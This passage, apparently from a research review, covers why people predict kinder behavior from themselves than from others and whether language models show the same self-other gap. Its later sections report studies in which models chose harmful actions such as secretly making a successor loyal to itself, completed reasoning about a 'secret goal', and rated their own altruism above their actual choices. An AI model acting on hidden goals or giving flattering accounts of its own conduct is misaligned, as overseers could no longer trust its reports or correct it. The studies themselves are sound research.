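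Vaz and colleagues found that people expected to feel worse about being cynical toward one person than toward a group, and that this expected discomfort led them to make kinder forecasts. Unequal information doesn't seem to explain the ordering. People's confidence in each estimate didn't account for the differences, as it should have if they rated groups lower because they were less sure about them.

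Feeling bad about being cynical is a motive, but not obviously a self-enhancing one, because its immediate effect is to make people think better of someone else. It might still serve a person's self-image if she feels bad about cynicism because she wants to see herself as fair. Her wish to think well of herself would then raise her opinion of individual strangers as well as of herself, and narrow the gap between the two.

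## Results that separate the four explanations

All four explanations predict that people will overestimate how generous they will be, so another study of charitable giving would do little to separate them. Their predictions differ more when people forecast something other than their own behavior, come from a culture that puts less weight on personal autonomy, or are predicting a bad act. Psychologists have rarely stated the explanations precisely enough to cover all these cases, so the table shows what the simplest version of each implies.

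| Explanation | One random student compared with the student body | Self-predictions in collectivist cultures | Forecasts of one's own cheating | Forecasts of others' cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect of base rates | Same forecast for both | More accurate only if people there apply base rates to themselves | Too high or too low, depending on the personal evidence | About right, if people know the rate |
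| Introspection illusion | Same forecast for both | More accurate if people there trust their intentions less | Too low, because most people mean to be honest | No clear prediction |
| Situational neglect | Same forecast for both | More accurate if people there see themselves as more constrained | Too low if they overlook temptation, too high if they overlook guilt | About right |
| Self-enhancement | Same forecast for both | More accurate if people there care less about standing out | Too low | Too high, if that flatters the forecaster by comparison |
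| **What researchers found** | Better behavior from the one student | More accurate | Too high on one task, about right on another | Too high |

### One student or the whole student body

Critcher and Dunning found at Yale that people expect more honesty from one random student than from students in general. They then ran six more experiments to choose among five accounts of the difference.

According to one account, *denominator neglect*, a figure like 2,500 students out of 5,000 can feel larger than a 50% chance, so people might give a higher number for one person to make the two feel equal. That would raise the forecast for an individual whatever the act was. Critcher and Dunning told 126 Cornell students about an invented experiment in which participants had to write an essay urging the university to cut services for students with special needs. Some forecasters read that writing it would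 help the experimenter, and others that refusing would mean standing up to him. Forecasters gave one participant a 49% chance of doing whatever their version presented as moral, and expected 39% of participants to do it. Denominator neglect can't explain why forecasts for the individual were higher than those for the group for writing the essay in one version and for refusing in the other.

According to two other accounts, people think better of individuals than of groups. Asked about one person, they may think of an unusually good example (*accessibility of angels*), or they may like individuals more than the groups they belong to, as Americans do with members of Congress and Congress itself (*person positivity*). If either account is right, people should also think an individual is less likely to do wrong. In the next experiment, 307 students made forecasts about five good acts, such as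 giving up a bus seat to an elderly person, and five bad ones, such as copying in an exam. On average, they gave one random student a 36% chance of doing each good act in the next month, but thought 28% of students would do it. For the bad acts, the figures were 26% and 23%. The difference for bad acts could easily be chance, and it is in the opposite direction from what both accounts predict.

Another 220 students used their own behavior as a guide to others, but they did so equally for one student and for the average student. This is evidence against *differential projection*, the idea that people might extend their flattering self-predictions to individual strangers more than to crowds.

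The remaining explanation, *differential sensitivity to constraints*, is that people assume others are basically selfish and then consider what restrains them. They think of conscience when judging an individual, and of social norms and pressure when judging a crowd. They also believe that good acts come more from conscience than from norms, but that the two prevent bad acts about equally. People should therefore give an individual more credit than a crowd only for good acts.

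Critcher and Dunning tested this by changing the constraints. When the good acts appealed to conscience, such as donating to Doctors Without Borders, forecasts for an individual were 10 points higher than forecasts for the population. When the acts had less moral appeal, such as donating to the US Chamber of Commerce, the difference was 3 points. In an experiment about splitting $10 with a partner, forecasters expected more selfishness from players in general when the choice was anonymous, but not from one random player. The pattern also appeared for behavior unrelated to morality. Berkeley students gave one student a 21% chance of starting a club and expected 12% of students to do so. For buying the most advertised smartphone, their forecasts for one student and for students in general were nearly identical.

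The evidence for the constraints is weaker than the evidence for the basic finding. The interaction in the donation experiment narrowly missed statistical significance, and the $10 experiment divided only 90 people among four groups. The Yale result is also hard to reconcile with the Cornell one, since academic honesty means not cheating, and the Cornell students expected as much exam copying from one student as from all of them. The wording may explain the difference, because the Yale question asked who had been honest, which presents good behavior as something a person does.

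One explanation probably isn't enough. *Thinking about Others versus Another* (Critcher and Dunning, 2014), a later review, adds two more causes. Condemning an individual feels crueler than condemning a crowd, and people give the benefit of the doubt to someone they might have to deal with. The review cites a study in which people rated photographs of unattractive women more kindly one by one than as a set. Attractive women got the same ratings either way, as expected if the kindness comes from reluctance to be harsh.

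None of the four explanations predicts a difference between people's forecasts for a stranger and for a crowd, because the forecaster has no inner evidence about either and no stake in flattering them. This difference leaves less of the self-other gap for the four to explain. In the three percentage experiments on ordinary good acts and honesty, it ranged from 8 to 14 points. If it were the same size in the daffodil and Prisoner's Dilemma studies, it would account for roughly 30% to 70% of the self-other gap there. The 2014 review similarly reports that people claim less superiority over one random individual than over the average person, even when the individual is whoever is sitting next to them.

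Asking people about one random peer, rather than their peers as a group, wouldn't reduce their error about themselves, but it would make them look worse at judging others. Students who thought 56% of their peers would buy a daffodil might have given one random peer a 64% to 70% chance, when the actual rate was 43%.

This also helps explain why Avendaño and colleagues' participants thought they were less likely than an acquaintance to do something bad but no more likely to do something good. An acquaintance is an individual, so people would assume she has a conscience when predicting her good acts. That would narrow the gap between their predictions for themselves and for her on good acts, but not on bad ones.

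The evidence for situational neglect can also be read another way. Students in the jigsaw study expected a group to affect the percentage of others who would help, but not their own chance of helping. But participants in Critcher and Dunning's study also expected one anonymous player to behave the same with or without social pressure. The students may therefore have exempted themselves partly out of a habit of ignoring the situation when predicting what any one person will do. Repeating the jigsaw study with a question about one other student would show how much of the result this habit explains.

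### Forecasts in collectivist cultures

Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008), in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?*, compared people from individualist cultures, which emphasize personal autonomy, with people from collectivist cultures, which emphasize social roles and group harmony. The individualists overestimated how generously they would share a reward, how much they would donate and how well they would avoid being rude. The collectivists generally predicted their own behavior more accurately, and both groups were roughly right about their peers.

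Dunning describes one of these studies, in which children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many candies they would give to other children and how many other children would give. A week later, the researchers asked them to donate. Children from individualist countries such as Britain gave many fewer candies than they had predicted, while children from collectivist countries such as Spain gave, on average, as many as they had predicted.

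Both groups predicted their peers accurately, so the British children evidently knew the base rate roughly but didn't apply it to themselves. The result also counts against any explanation that makes the error unavoidable. People in both Spain and Britain have access to their own intentions but not to other people's, so access alone can't be the cause. Cultures could still differ in how much people trust their own intentions.

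The Spanish children accurately forecast one another's donations. This makes it less likely that they knew themselves no better, but felt more bound by what they had told the researchers and so gave what they had forecast for themselves. Feeling bound would have raised their donations, so their forecasts of one another should have been too low unless they had foreseen this effect.

Dunning's explanation is that people who see themselves as part of a group are more likely to allow for constraints on their own behavior. This would point to situational neglect, but a weaker wish to stand out or less confidence in one's intentions would produce the same results. Comparing cultures can't separate these causes because cultures differ in all three.

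Countries also differ in ways other than collectivism. Steve Loughnan and colleagues studied self-enhancement in 15 nations and found that income inequality predicted its strength better than individualism did, according to their abstract in National Affairs' *People of the world*. They measured people's ratings of themselves, not their predictions of their own behavior. Still, if people care more about being above average where incomes are unequal, that would be evidence for a motive rather than a mistake about situations. Differences between countries are less likely to explain the result of Balcetis and colleagues' fourth study, because they drew the individualists and the collectivists from the same cultural group and still found that the collectivists predicted their own behavior better.

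### People who cheated less than they expected

In most of these studies, people forecast their own good acts and thought too well of themselves. Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011), in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, asked about cheating and found that people overestimated how much they would cheat.

Some students at the University of Toronto did 15 simple but tedious sums and were promised $5 for getting at least ten right. Because of a supposed software glitch, pressing the space bar revealed the answer, and the students believed nobody could tell whether they had pressed it. Other students saw the same sums one at a time and said whether they would reveal each answer. On average, they predicted they would cheat on 4.8 sums, while those who took the test cheated on 1.0.

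Teper and colleagues attribute this to emotion. All the students wore sensors that measured their heart activity and sweating, although an on-screen message had said the recording was over. Students who had the chance to cheat showed more arousal than those who only imagined having it. On this account, the forecasters thought about the $5 without feeling the guilt or unease that would have stopped them from cheating.

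The physiological evidence for that step is thin. Higher arousal correlated with less cheating, but the calculation combined actual cheating in one group with predicted cheating in the other. The forecasters were calmer and predicted more cheating, so this correlation would appear even if arousal had never stopped anyone from cheating. Students who could cheat also sweated no more than a third group who did the sums without the glitch, though the heart measures did differ. Students wearing electrodes may also have suspected that someone was checking.

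The behavioral result is much better supported. Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad repeated the test online in a registered report, which means a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. According to Urban (2024), in *Published in JESP*, predicted cheating exceeded actual cheating by 0.69 standard deviations in an experiment with 1,839 people in Canada and by 0.72 in one with 1,381 people in the United States, compared with 0.98 in the original study. Online participants wore no electrodes, although some may have suspected that the website recorded their key presses. An intervention meant to correct the forecasts had no effect.

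Bø and Sjåstad also tried a *mind game*, in which players privately choose a number, watch a die roll and report whether it matched. They found almost no difference between predicted and actual cheating (a correlation of 0.03). Players can cheat in this game by changing the number in their heads, whereas revealing an answer takes a separate keystroke for each sum. Cheating in the mind game may therefore cause less guilt, leaving forecasters with less to overlook, but the experiment didn't test this.

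People in the arithmetic study overestimated how much they would cheat. This counts against the simplest form of self-enhancement, since people who want to think well of themselves shouldn't make that error. It also counts somewhat against the idea that people trust their good intentions too much. Situational neglect explains the result best, provided that the situation includes feelings a person can't control, as it does in Dunning's account. People who overlook something that will restrain them expect to behave worse than they do, while those who overlook a temptation or a barrier to doing good expect to behave better. Teper and colleagues similarly reconcile their result with Epley and Dunning's by suggesting that the emotions in the earlier studies may have undermined good behavior. But an explanation that allows errors in either direction is easy to fit after the fact. To test it, researchers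 would have to measure the emotion first and use it to predict the direction of the error.

Self-enhancement remains a possible explanation in a comparative form, since people who expect to cheat can still feel superior if they expect worse of everyone else. In both of Bø and Sjåstad's experiments, participants predicted that other people would cheat much more than they would.

On both tasks, people's average forecast about themselves was also closer to the truth than their average forecast about others, which is the reverse of the usual finding. On the sums, people overestimated their own cheating, and other people's by more. In the mind game, their forecasts about themselves were about right, so their higher forecasts about others must have been too high.

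### Overestimating other people's dishonesty

Those are only two tasks, but there is much more evidence about forecasts of other people's cheating. In *Beliefs versus Reality*, Jareef Martuza, Helge Thorbjørnsen and Sjåstad combined 31 comparisons from 11 of their own experiments, with 8,126 responses. Participants could lie anonymously for a small bonus, and they estimated what percentage of others would lie. Their estimates were 13.6 percentage points too high on average. Of the participants, 63.5% overestimated by at least five points, and only about a quarter underestimated.

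Most of the experiments used a game like the mind game, according to Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie*. Nobody can tell which players lied, but the researchers can work out how many did. With a six-sided die, one player in six should guess correctly. If a share c of the others lie, the share who report a match is

1/6 + (5/6) × c

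If 42% of players report a match, c is about 30%, which is roughly the rate of cheating that Martuza gives for these studies. The method leaves it somewhat unclear whether forecasters were estimating the share of players who would lie if they lost or the share who actually lie. In this example those shares are 30% and 25%, because some of the would-be liars win honestly. The five-point difference is too small to explain an error of 13.6 points, and counting only the lies told would make the error larger.

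Different kinds of people make this error. Martuza and colleagues found it among participants who had been honest and those who hadn't. A separate sample of 285 managers expected 55% of people to lie in the die game, which was about 25 percentage points too high. However, all the participants were Americans recruited online and most of the games were alike, so the 31 comparisons are less varied than a reader might expect.

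People are therefore not generally accurate about others. The peer predictions for daffodils were too generous by 13 points, and these are too cynical by about the same amount. Critcher and Dunning cite other work in which people underestimated how many others would be trustworthy in an economic game and how many would agree to help someone who asked. The claim that people know others better than themselves fits voluntary good acts such as giving and voting, but not small-scale cheating.

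One possible reason is that people have often seen whether others give or vote, but rarely find out who lied about a die. The Prisoner's Dilemma results count against this, because students' forecasts were only three points off even though few of them can have watched strangers play it. Another possibility is that forecasters partly overestimate whatever act the question names. They overestimated how many people would do the good act named in the charity, voting and jigsaw studies, and the bad act named in the die games. The underestimates of trustworthiness and helpfulness show that this can't be a general rule, but it would be easy to test by asking half the die-game forecasters how many people would be honest.

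These results also limit how much base-rate neglect can explain, because people in the die games started with the wrong rate. In another sample of 981 adults, Martuza and colleagues told some participants that about 70% of people are honest in such tests. Those participants then reported more trust in people generally, which suggests they hadn't known the correct figure.

Ignoring a base rate can help when people have it wrong. Dunning advises people who want to predict their own behavior to ask what others are likely to do. Participants in the mind game who followed that advice would have raised their self-predictions, which were already about right.

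### Projecting one's own temptation

Simão and Mata (2023), in *Self-other differences in social mindfulness*, propose that this cynicism arises because people notice their own selfish impulses and assume that others have the same impulses and give in to them. This explanation isn't among the four.

Simão and Mata used a task in which a person chooses first from three objects, such as two green apples and one red one. Taking the red apple leaves the next person with no choice of color, so the researchers count it as selfish. In their first study, 77 students took the unique object in 59.4% of their choices and predicted that someone else would take it in 63.6%. This difference of about four points just reached statistical significance.

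In the second study, 121 students also reported how torn they had felt and estimated what percentage of people would choose the same object. Considerate choices involved more conflict than selfish ones (3.2 against 2.5 on a 9-point scale). Each extra point of conflict went with an estimate about three percentage points lower. A student who was tempted by the red apple but left it for the next person was therefore more likely to expect others to take it.

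However, the calculation also covered selfish choices. A student who hesitated before taking the red apple would also have expected fewer people to choose as she did, and therefore more kindness from others. People may just take feeling torn as a sign that the choice is close, and so expect others to divide more evenly. The overall result is cynical because the considerate choices involved more conflict. The effect is small, with conflict accounting for a difference of about 1.7 percentage points between considerate and selfish choosers in how far they expected others to choose as they had.

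The task also has no independent measure of behavior. The apples were hypothetical and students only said what they thought they would take, so nobody knows whether they were too pessimistic about others or too favorable about themselves.

Simão and Mata argue that their results don't fit *defensive projection*, in which people protect their self-image by seeing their own bad traits in others. Their considerate participants admitted to having been tempted, which people protecting their self-image might be expected to hide. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because people may be proud of resisting temptation.

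Projected temptation could still explain why Martuza and colleagues found the same error in honest and dishonest people. Someone who cheated may assume that others did too, and someone who was tempted but stayed honest may assume that others gave in. Dolan reports that people overestimated others' dishonesty more in games with real money than in imaginary shopping scenarios, and that the researchers suspect people project the stronger temptation onto others. If honest people who felt no temptation made the same error, that would be evidence against this explanation.

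It also fits an older finding, described by Dunning, that college students have private reservations about heavy drinking but don't realize that others share them, so they go along with the crowd. In both cases, people credit others with the impulse but not with the restraint they feel in themselves. The introspection illusion predicts a different failing, that people ignore inner evidence when they judge others. Instead, people seem to use part of their own inner evidence as a guide to others and leave out the rest.

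### How the causes combine

The four explanations describe different steps in making a forecast, and one person can go wrong at several of them. In Kahneman and Tversky's rule, situational neglect distorts the personal estimate, while the introspection illusion leads people to give that estimate too much weight and the base rate too little. Base-rate neglect and the introspection illusion can therefore be two descriptions of the same error. A wish to look good can affect either step, by making a kind impulse easier to recall or by making the base rate seem to describe other people.

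Suppose that 40% of students give to a street collection, and that a student who is keener than most intends to give. Based on her intention alone, she would estimate her chance of giving at 90%, but she will be in a hurry, which should lower her personal estimate to 70%. Suppose also that such estimates deserve a weight of 0.3, but she gives hers 0.8. These invented numbers illustrate how the errors combine.

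| | She allows for the hurry (70%) | She overlooks the hurry (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weight (0.3) | 49% | 55% |
| Too much weight (0.8) | 64% | 80% |

Overlooking the hurry adds 6 points to an otherwise correct forecast, and giving the estimate too much weight adds 15. Together they add 31 points rather than 21, because the extra weight magnifies the mistake in the estimate. It would also magnify a pessimistic mistake, such as imagining a chance to cheat but not the guilt that would come with it.

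This makes it hard to say how much of the error each cause produced. If one experimenter taught the student to trust her intention less, her forecast would drop from 80% to 55%, which removes 25 of the 31 points of error. If another reminded her about the hurry instead, it would drop from 80% to 64%, which removes 16. The first could report that misplaced trust caused four-fifths of the error and the second that situational neglect caused half, and both would have measured correctly.

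## How each mechanism could reach a language model

A human mechanism, or something with the same effect, could reach a language model by three routes: *imitation* of how people write about themselves and others, *reward* during post-training for sounding like a good assistant, and *introspective access*, meaning that the model draws on its own internal states to produce an answer. A single answer can depend on all three. For example, an assistant might predict that it would admit a mistake to a customer who hadn't noticed it. This prediction involves introspective access only if it was affected by the internal states that would govern the assistant's behavior with the customer.

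### What each route can carry

A base model learns to match what people write, including their mistakes. If 83% of the students who write about a charity sale say they will buy a flower, a model that predicts such text perfectly will write "yes" about 83% of the time, however few students buy one. More training on this text wouldn't remove the error, because the model already matches the text. The same model might give the share who bought a flower, say 43%, if it were completing the results section of an article about the sale.

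A language model could inherit the neglect of base rates by imitating how people explain their predictions. Someone explaining why she will finish her thesis on time writes about her plan and not about when other students finished. A model that imitates her explanation will leave the other students out too, even if it could give their finishing times when asked.

Training text also contains many sentences in which people claim a situation wouldn't have affected them, such as "I would have helped no matter who was watching". But it also contains accounts of Milgram's experiments, so a model may recognize a famous situation and base its answer on the published result. Experimenters need unfamiliar situations to find out whether a model neglects a situation's influence. Introspective access wouldn't help a model much here, because a model answering a short, calm question isn't in the states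 it will be in after fifty steps of a difficult task. Similarly, students in an ordinary mood couldn't examine a bad mood that hadn't started.

A language model can pick up one part of the introspection illusion from text alone, which is making confident claims of self-insight ("I know myself, and I'd never do that"). The other part, giving too much weight to one's real intentions, requires the model to have states that work like intentions and affect its answer.

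In a language model, training rewards could have the same effect as a person's wish to see themselves favorably. If raters prefer an assistant that describes itself as honest, post-training makes such descriptions more likely, whether or not the model wants anything. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski et al., 2026) compares this to a person giving socially desirable answers, except that whoever prepared the training data manages the impression.

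An experiment might show a difference between a reward and a motive. In a study by Dunning and colleagues, students became more self-serving after failing a test. There is no obvious reason why a reward that acted during training would have more effect after a failure, so a model that only learned to sound good should flatter itself just as much whether or not it has just been told that it failed. A model that imitates people might become more self-serving after failing, as the students did.

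Imitation and reward also work together. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on a research blog of the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, an assistant can keep human habits that no developer rewarded. They describe a Claude model that was running a vending machine business and told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. They are unsure how completely their proposal explains AI assistants.

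### The reference-class problem

A student who wants to correct her forecast can ask what other students do, but it is much less clear whose behavior a language model should look up. The relevant population may be AI assistants, earlier versions of the same model, or the same model on other occasions. The model's training text contains a lot about how often people vote, cheat and give to charity, but it may contain little about the last two of these groups.

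Text about AI is partly fiction and speculation. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model completed the phrase with making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. They find it very implausible that post-training had encouraged that goal.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured how much such text matters. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the material about AI. They then gave each base model scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between a safe action and a harmful but tempting one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. The extra training documents covered situations similar to some of these scenarios, but the researchers had written none for the others.

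| Text about AI in the training data | Harmful choices, scenarios with matching documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up only about 1% of the training text. They had much more effect when they showed AI behaving well than badly, even though the rate of harmful choices had more room to rise than to fall. The choices are answers to multiple-choice questions, so they are closer to predictions of what an AI assistant would do than to records of actual behavior.

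Some of this effect survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. But the model trained on extra documents about AI behaving badly also chose it less often than the ordinary one, so models don't simply adopt the AI behavior described in their training data.

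Even an accurate base rate for AI assistants would help with some forecasts much more than others. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models on nine sets of tasks and estimated the share of each model's reliable variation across situations that the other models' behavior did not explain. That share was about 4% for which school and university subjects a model found difficult, but about 97% for when it broke a company's rules while acting as an agent. A model could safely forecast its exam results by saying what AI models in general would score, but the same approach would tell it almost nothing about which situations would lead it to break a company's rules.

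### What the routes predict

If a researcher compares a base model with its post-trained version, the three routes lead to different expectations.

| Route | Base model | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A self-other gap like the human one when it continues a person's writing | The gap remains, as far as the assistant resembles the people in the text |
| Reward | No gap beyond the one from imitation | More favorable answers about itself, mainly where the approved answer is obvious |
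| Introspective access | Answers that vary with its internal states, if learning to predict text is enough to build access | Such answers appear or become more accurate, if post-training builds access |

Introspective access alone doesn't predict flattery. It predicts accuracy, unless the model also gives its inner evidence the wrong weight.

Post-training changes behavior as well as self-description. If it raises a model's self-rated honesty and its actual honesty by 20 points each, its level error doesn't change. A more favorable self-description is therefore evidence of an error only if someone has checked it against the model's behavior.

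### Where the assistant's "I" comes from

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, followed a small version of OLMo 2, a model whose developers published its training data and intermediate stages. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a dataset similar to the base model's training text. In the sample conversations used for post-training, it occurs about 2,664 times per billion.

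The finished base model referred to itself as an AI in 1.8% of its continuations. After training on the sample conversations, it did so in 31.1%, and later stages hardly changed that. Of the cases where base versions wrote as an AI, 74% came from prompts that asked them to continue a story about a chatbot.

This complicates any test of self-prediction in a base model. The model processes "What would you do?" as a line in a document, where the speaker who replies is usually a person. If it gives a rosy answer, the natural explanation is that it is imitating a person rather than describing itself. This habit partly remains after post-training. When Šekrst asked the post-trained version to write diary entries as itself, 24 of the 25 entries described a human day, with birdsong, a walk by a river or a jog in the park. This version has only about a billion parameters, and assistants with far more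 post-training may write about themselves differently.

Comparisons like this mix two changes, because researchers normally give base models plain text and give post-trained models a *chat template*, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. The post-trained OLMo 2 referred to itself as an AI 33.8% of the time with its template and 5.2% without it. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) separated the two changes in eight pairs of models, using questions that invited them to talk about themselves. Disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" appeared in 12% of the base models' answers, 36% of the post-trained models' answers without the template, and 53% with it. Post-training added 24 percentage points and the template added another 17. These shares might be different if the template were added before post-training, but Maczan didn't test base models with the template.

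The character that post-training selects seems to be based largely on people. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of post-trained models while they played up to 275 roles, such as a jester or an editor, and while they answered as usual. The researchers subtracted the average activity for the roles from the average for the usual answers to get a direction in the network's activity that represents being the assistant.

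Lu and colleagues then pushed two base models in that direction while the models completed sentences such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". The completions moved toward supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and toward traits such as friendly and kind. The base models had had no assistant training, so the direction must have drawn on characters they had already learned from text. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters and later acquires other associations, such as being an AI.

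If so, it may also inherit the way helpful people describe themselves, including how sure they are that they will do the right thing. The experiment doesn't test this, because it shows which character a model adopts but not how well that character predicts its own behavior.

### Self-descriptions before and after post-training

Plisiecki and colleagues came closest to measuring a self-other gap in base models. They gave a questionnaire to 206 models, including 67 base models paired with their post-trained versions. Each model answered once as itself and once as a simulated person. Some items described warmth and meaning ("even little things can make me happy"), and others described distress, flaws or ambitions that people might disapprove of.

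Post-training raised agreement with the warm items in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward route predicts this increase, which occurred in models from all 11 organizations in the study.

The base models already agreed more with the items about distress and flaws when answering as a simulated person than as themselves, by 0.09 on average. Post-training changed this gap much less consistently than it changed the warm items, though in one Qwen model the gap rose from −0.02 to 0.37. A gap before post-training is consistent with imitation, since people also admit fewer faults in themselves than they see in others. But answering "as itself" may mean little to a base model. A model that denies feeling anxious in its body could also be right, in which case the gap isn't a flattering mistake.

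Šekrst used another method and found a difference in the opposite direction. The base version of OLMo 2 gave a slightly higher probability to sentences like "I feel anxious today" than to "You feel anxious today", and post-training reversed this. The base model's result may have little to do with self-judgment, because people write about their own feelings more often than they tell others what they feel. However, a check on individual sentences didn't support this explanation, and Šekrst draws no conclusion from the reversal.

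Neither study checked the descriptions against behavior. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) came closer by comparing models' questionnaire scores with the probabilities the models assigned to ready-made replies to real users' questions. Earlier work with 681 people had linked the replies to particular values. Across four pairs of base and post-trained models, questionnaire scores for caring about others rose after post-training in 11 of 12 comparisons. Scores based on the replies rose in 7 and fell in 5, which is about what chance would produce.

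Post-training therefore made the models describe themselves as kinder without consistently making kind replies more likely. It is also obvious what the questionnaires measure. An item about having "a forgiving nature" nearly names the trait, while a question about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly film outing doesn't. Post-training made the models' answers follow the value behind each item more closely, but this effect disappeared when Song and colleagues reworded the items to make the value less obvious. This pattern is consistent with training that rewarded approved answers when the question made the value being tested easy to recognize. The sample is small, though, and the probability a model assigns to a ready-made reply isn't quite the same as what it writes freely.

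### Predictions of other people

The self-other gap also depends on what a model predicts about others, and post-training changes that too. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds, such as bargaining over money or playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers correlated the probabilities that each model gave to the options at each decision with what people chose.

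| Decisions to predict | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games of several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The numbers are counts of comparisons between paired models, excluding pairs in which neither model predicted well or at least one gave too little probability to the available options. When both versions received the same plain text, the base models still won about five comparisons for each one they lost, so the chat template doesn't explain their advantage. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt asked for a prediction of what a human would do, so the post-trained models don't seem to have been merely playing the game as they would themselves.

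Even within the longer games, post-trained models did better in the first round and worse from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues infer that post-training shifts predictions toward how people ought to act. This makes the predictions more accurate when people roughly follow textbook strategy, but less accurate once they start to retaliate, bluff or repay favors.

"Ought" here could mean what game theory prescribes or what people approve of, though, and the direct evidence is about the first. In games played once, post-trained models' predictions had a correlation of .41 with game theory's solution, against .28 for base models. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, that solution is to betray the other player, which raters usually wouldn't approve of in an assistant. The results are stronger evidence that post-training favors textbook answers than that it makes a model think too well of people.

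These correlations also measure only ranking accuracy, so they can't show whether either version overpredicts cooperation overall. If post-training does make a model's predictions about people more favorable, its peer predictions would rise along with its self-predictions, and the gap between them could stay the same while both became less accurate.

### Access to internal states

Experiments on whether models can detect changes in their own states show a clear difference between training stages. Researchers add a pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as bread, to a running model and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. A model with some access to its own states should answer "yes" more often with an injection than without one.

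*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the base version of Gemma 3 27B said it detected an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without one, so its answers didn't help distinguish the two. The post-trained version gave no false alarms and detected about 11% of injections at one strength. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that none of the base models tested did better than chance.

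OLMo 3.1 32B gained the ability only after the stage in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Detections then exceeded false alarms by about 10 percentage points. The previous stage, training on sample conversations, hadn't produced the ability. Learning from answer pairs doesn't reward a model for reporting its states correctly, so the ability seems to be a by-product.

Post-training also partly hides a model's introspective access. Removing the direction in Gemma's activity that produces refusals raised detection from 11% to 64%, with 7% false alarms. The researchers suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts as they learn to refuse requests. If so, reward could suppress reports that introspective access would otherwise allow.

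Noticing an artificial disturbance is very different from predicting one's own future behavior. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cautions that when studies train models specifically to report on themselves, the training may create a new mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general ability.

### The missing comparison

No study appears to have asked base models to predict both their own behavior and their peers', then checked those predictions against actual behavior. Plisiecki and colleagues compared self-descriptions with descriptions of a simulated person, and Shapira and colleagues scored predictions of other people, but neither compared a base model's predictions about itself with its behavior. The claim that models pick up the human self-other gap from text has therefore not been tested directly.

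Such a test is possible even though a base model has no settled self. A researcher could have the model continue many first-person passages in which students say whether they will buy a flower next month, and many in which they guess how many of their classmates will. The model could then continue the same students' diaries from the day after the sale. If the students in the text say they will buy a flower more often than they do, and predict their classmates' purchases more accurately, imitation alone is enough to produce the human pattern. The diaries would show only what people write about their behavior, which may be more flattering than what they did.

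## Whether language models judge themselves more kindly than others

Post-trained assistants are easier to test than base models because they answer direct questions about themselves. Since 2025, researchers have asked them how altruistic they are, whether they would report a crime, who caused a failed task and why a colleague acted as he did. The daffodil study measured a self-prediction, a peer prediction and an actual rate, but few of these experiments measured all three.

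Comparing a model with people also creates a problem that the student experiments didn't have. The Cornell students belonged to the group they were predicting, so one actual rate applied to both kinds of prediction. A model and people can have different actual rates. If S is the model's average prediction for itself and P its average prediction for people, then

S − P = (S − model's actual rate) − (P − people's actual rate) + (model's actual rate − people's actual rate)

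The first two terms are errors, as before, but the last is a real difference in behavior. So a model's prediction that it will behave better than people could be either biased in its own favor or accurate.

### Claimed altruism

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared what 24 models claimed about their altruism with what they chose. Each model rated 15 statements about itself on a 7-point scale, such as that it usually encourages users to do small favors that help someone else a lot. It also answered 17 dilemmas three times each, choosing between an option that helped others and one that served the person deciding. Converted to percentages, the self-ratings averaged 77.5%, but the models chose the helpful option only 65.6% of the time. Eighteen of the 24 models rated themselves more than five percentage points above their choices. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap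 (89% against 56%), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated itself slightly below its choices (81% against 85%).

Andric concludes that models overestimate their own altruism, but the two percentages measure different things. One is a position on an agreement scale, and the other is a share of choices. The dilemmas included donating all of $100 or keeping it all, and swimming out to a drowning stranger or waiting for help. A model's self-report that it encourages small favors could be accurate even if the model advised against donating the $100 and against swimming out. Easier dilemmas would have shrunk the gap without any change in the self-reports.

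A habit of agreeing could also explain the self-ratings. Agreement raises the altruism score on 12 of the 15 statements and lowers it on the other three. A model that strongly agreed with everything, even statements that contradict each other, would average (12 × 7 + 3 × 1) ÷ 15 = 5.8 on the 7-point scale, which converts to 80%. The models' actual average was only 2.5 percentage points lower.

Andric also had the models choose as if they were advising a friend, so the "behavior" was a recommendation. This is only a partial mismatch with the 15 statements, many of which are about what the model recommends to users.

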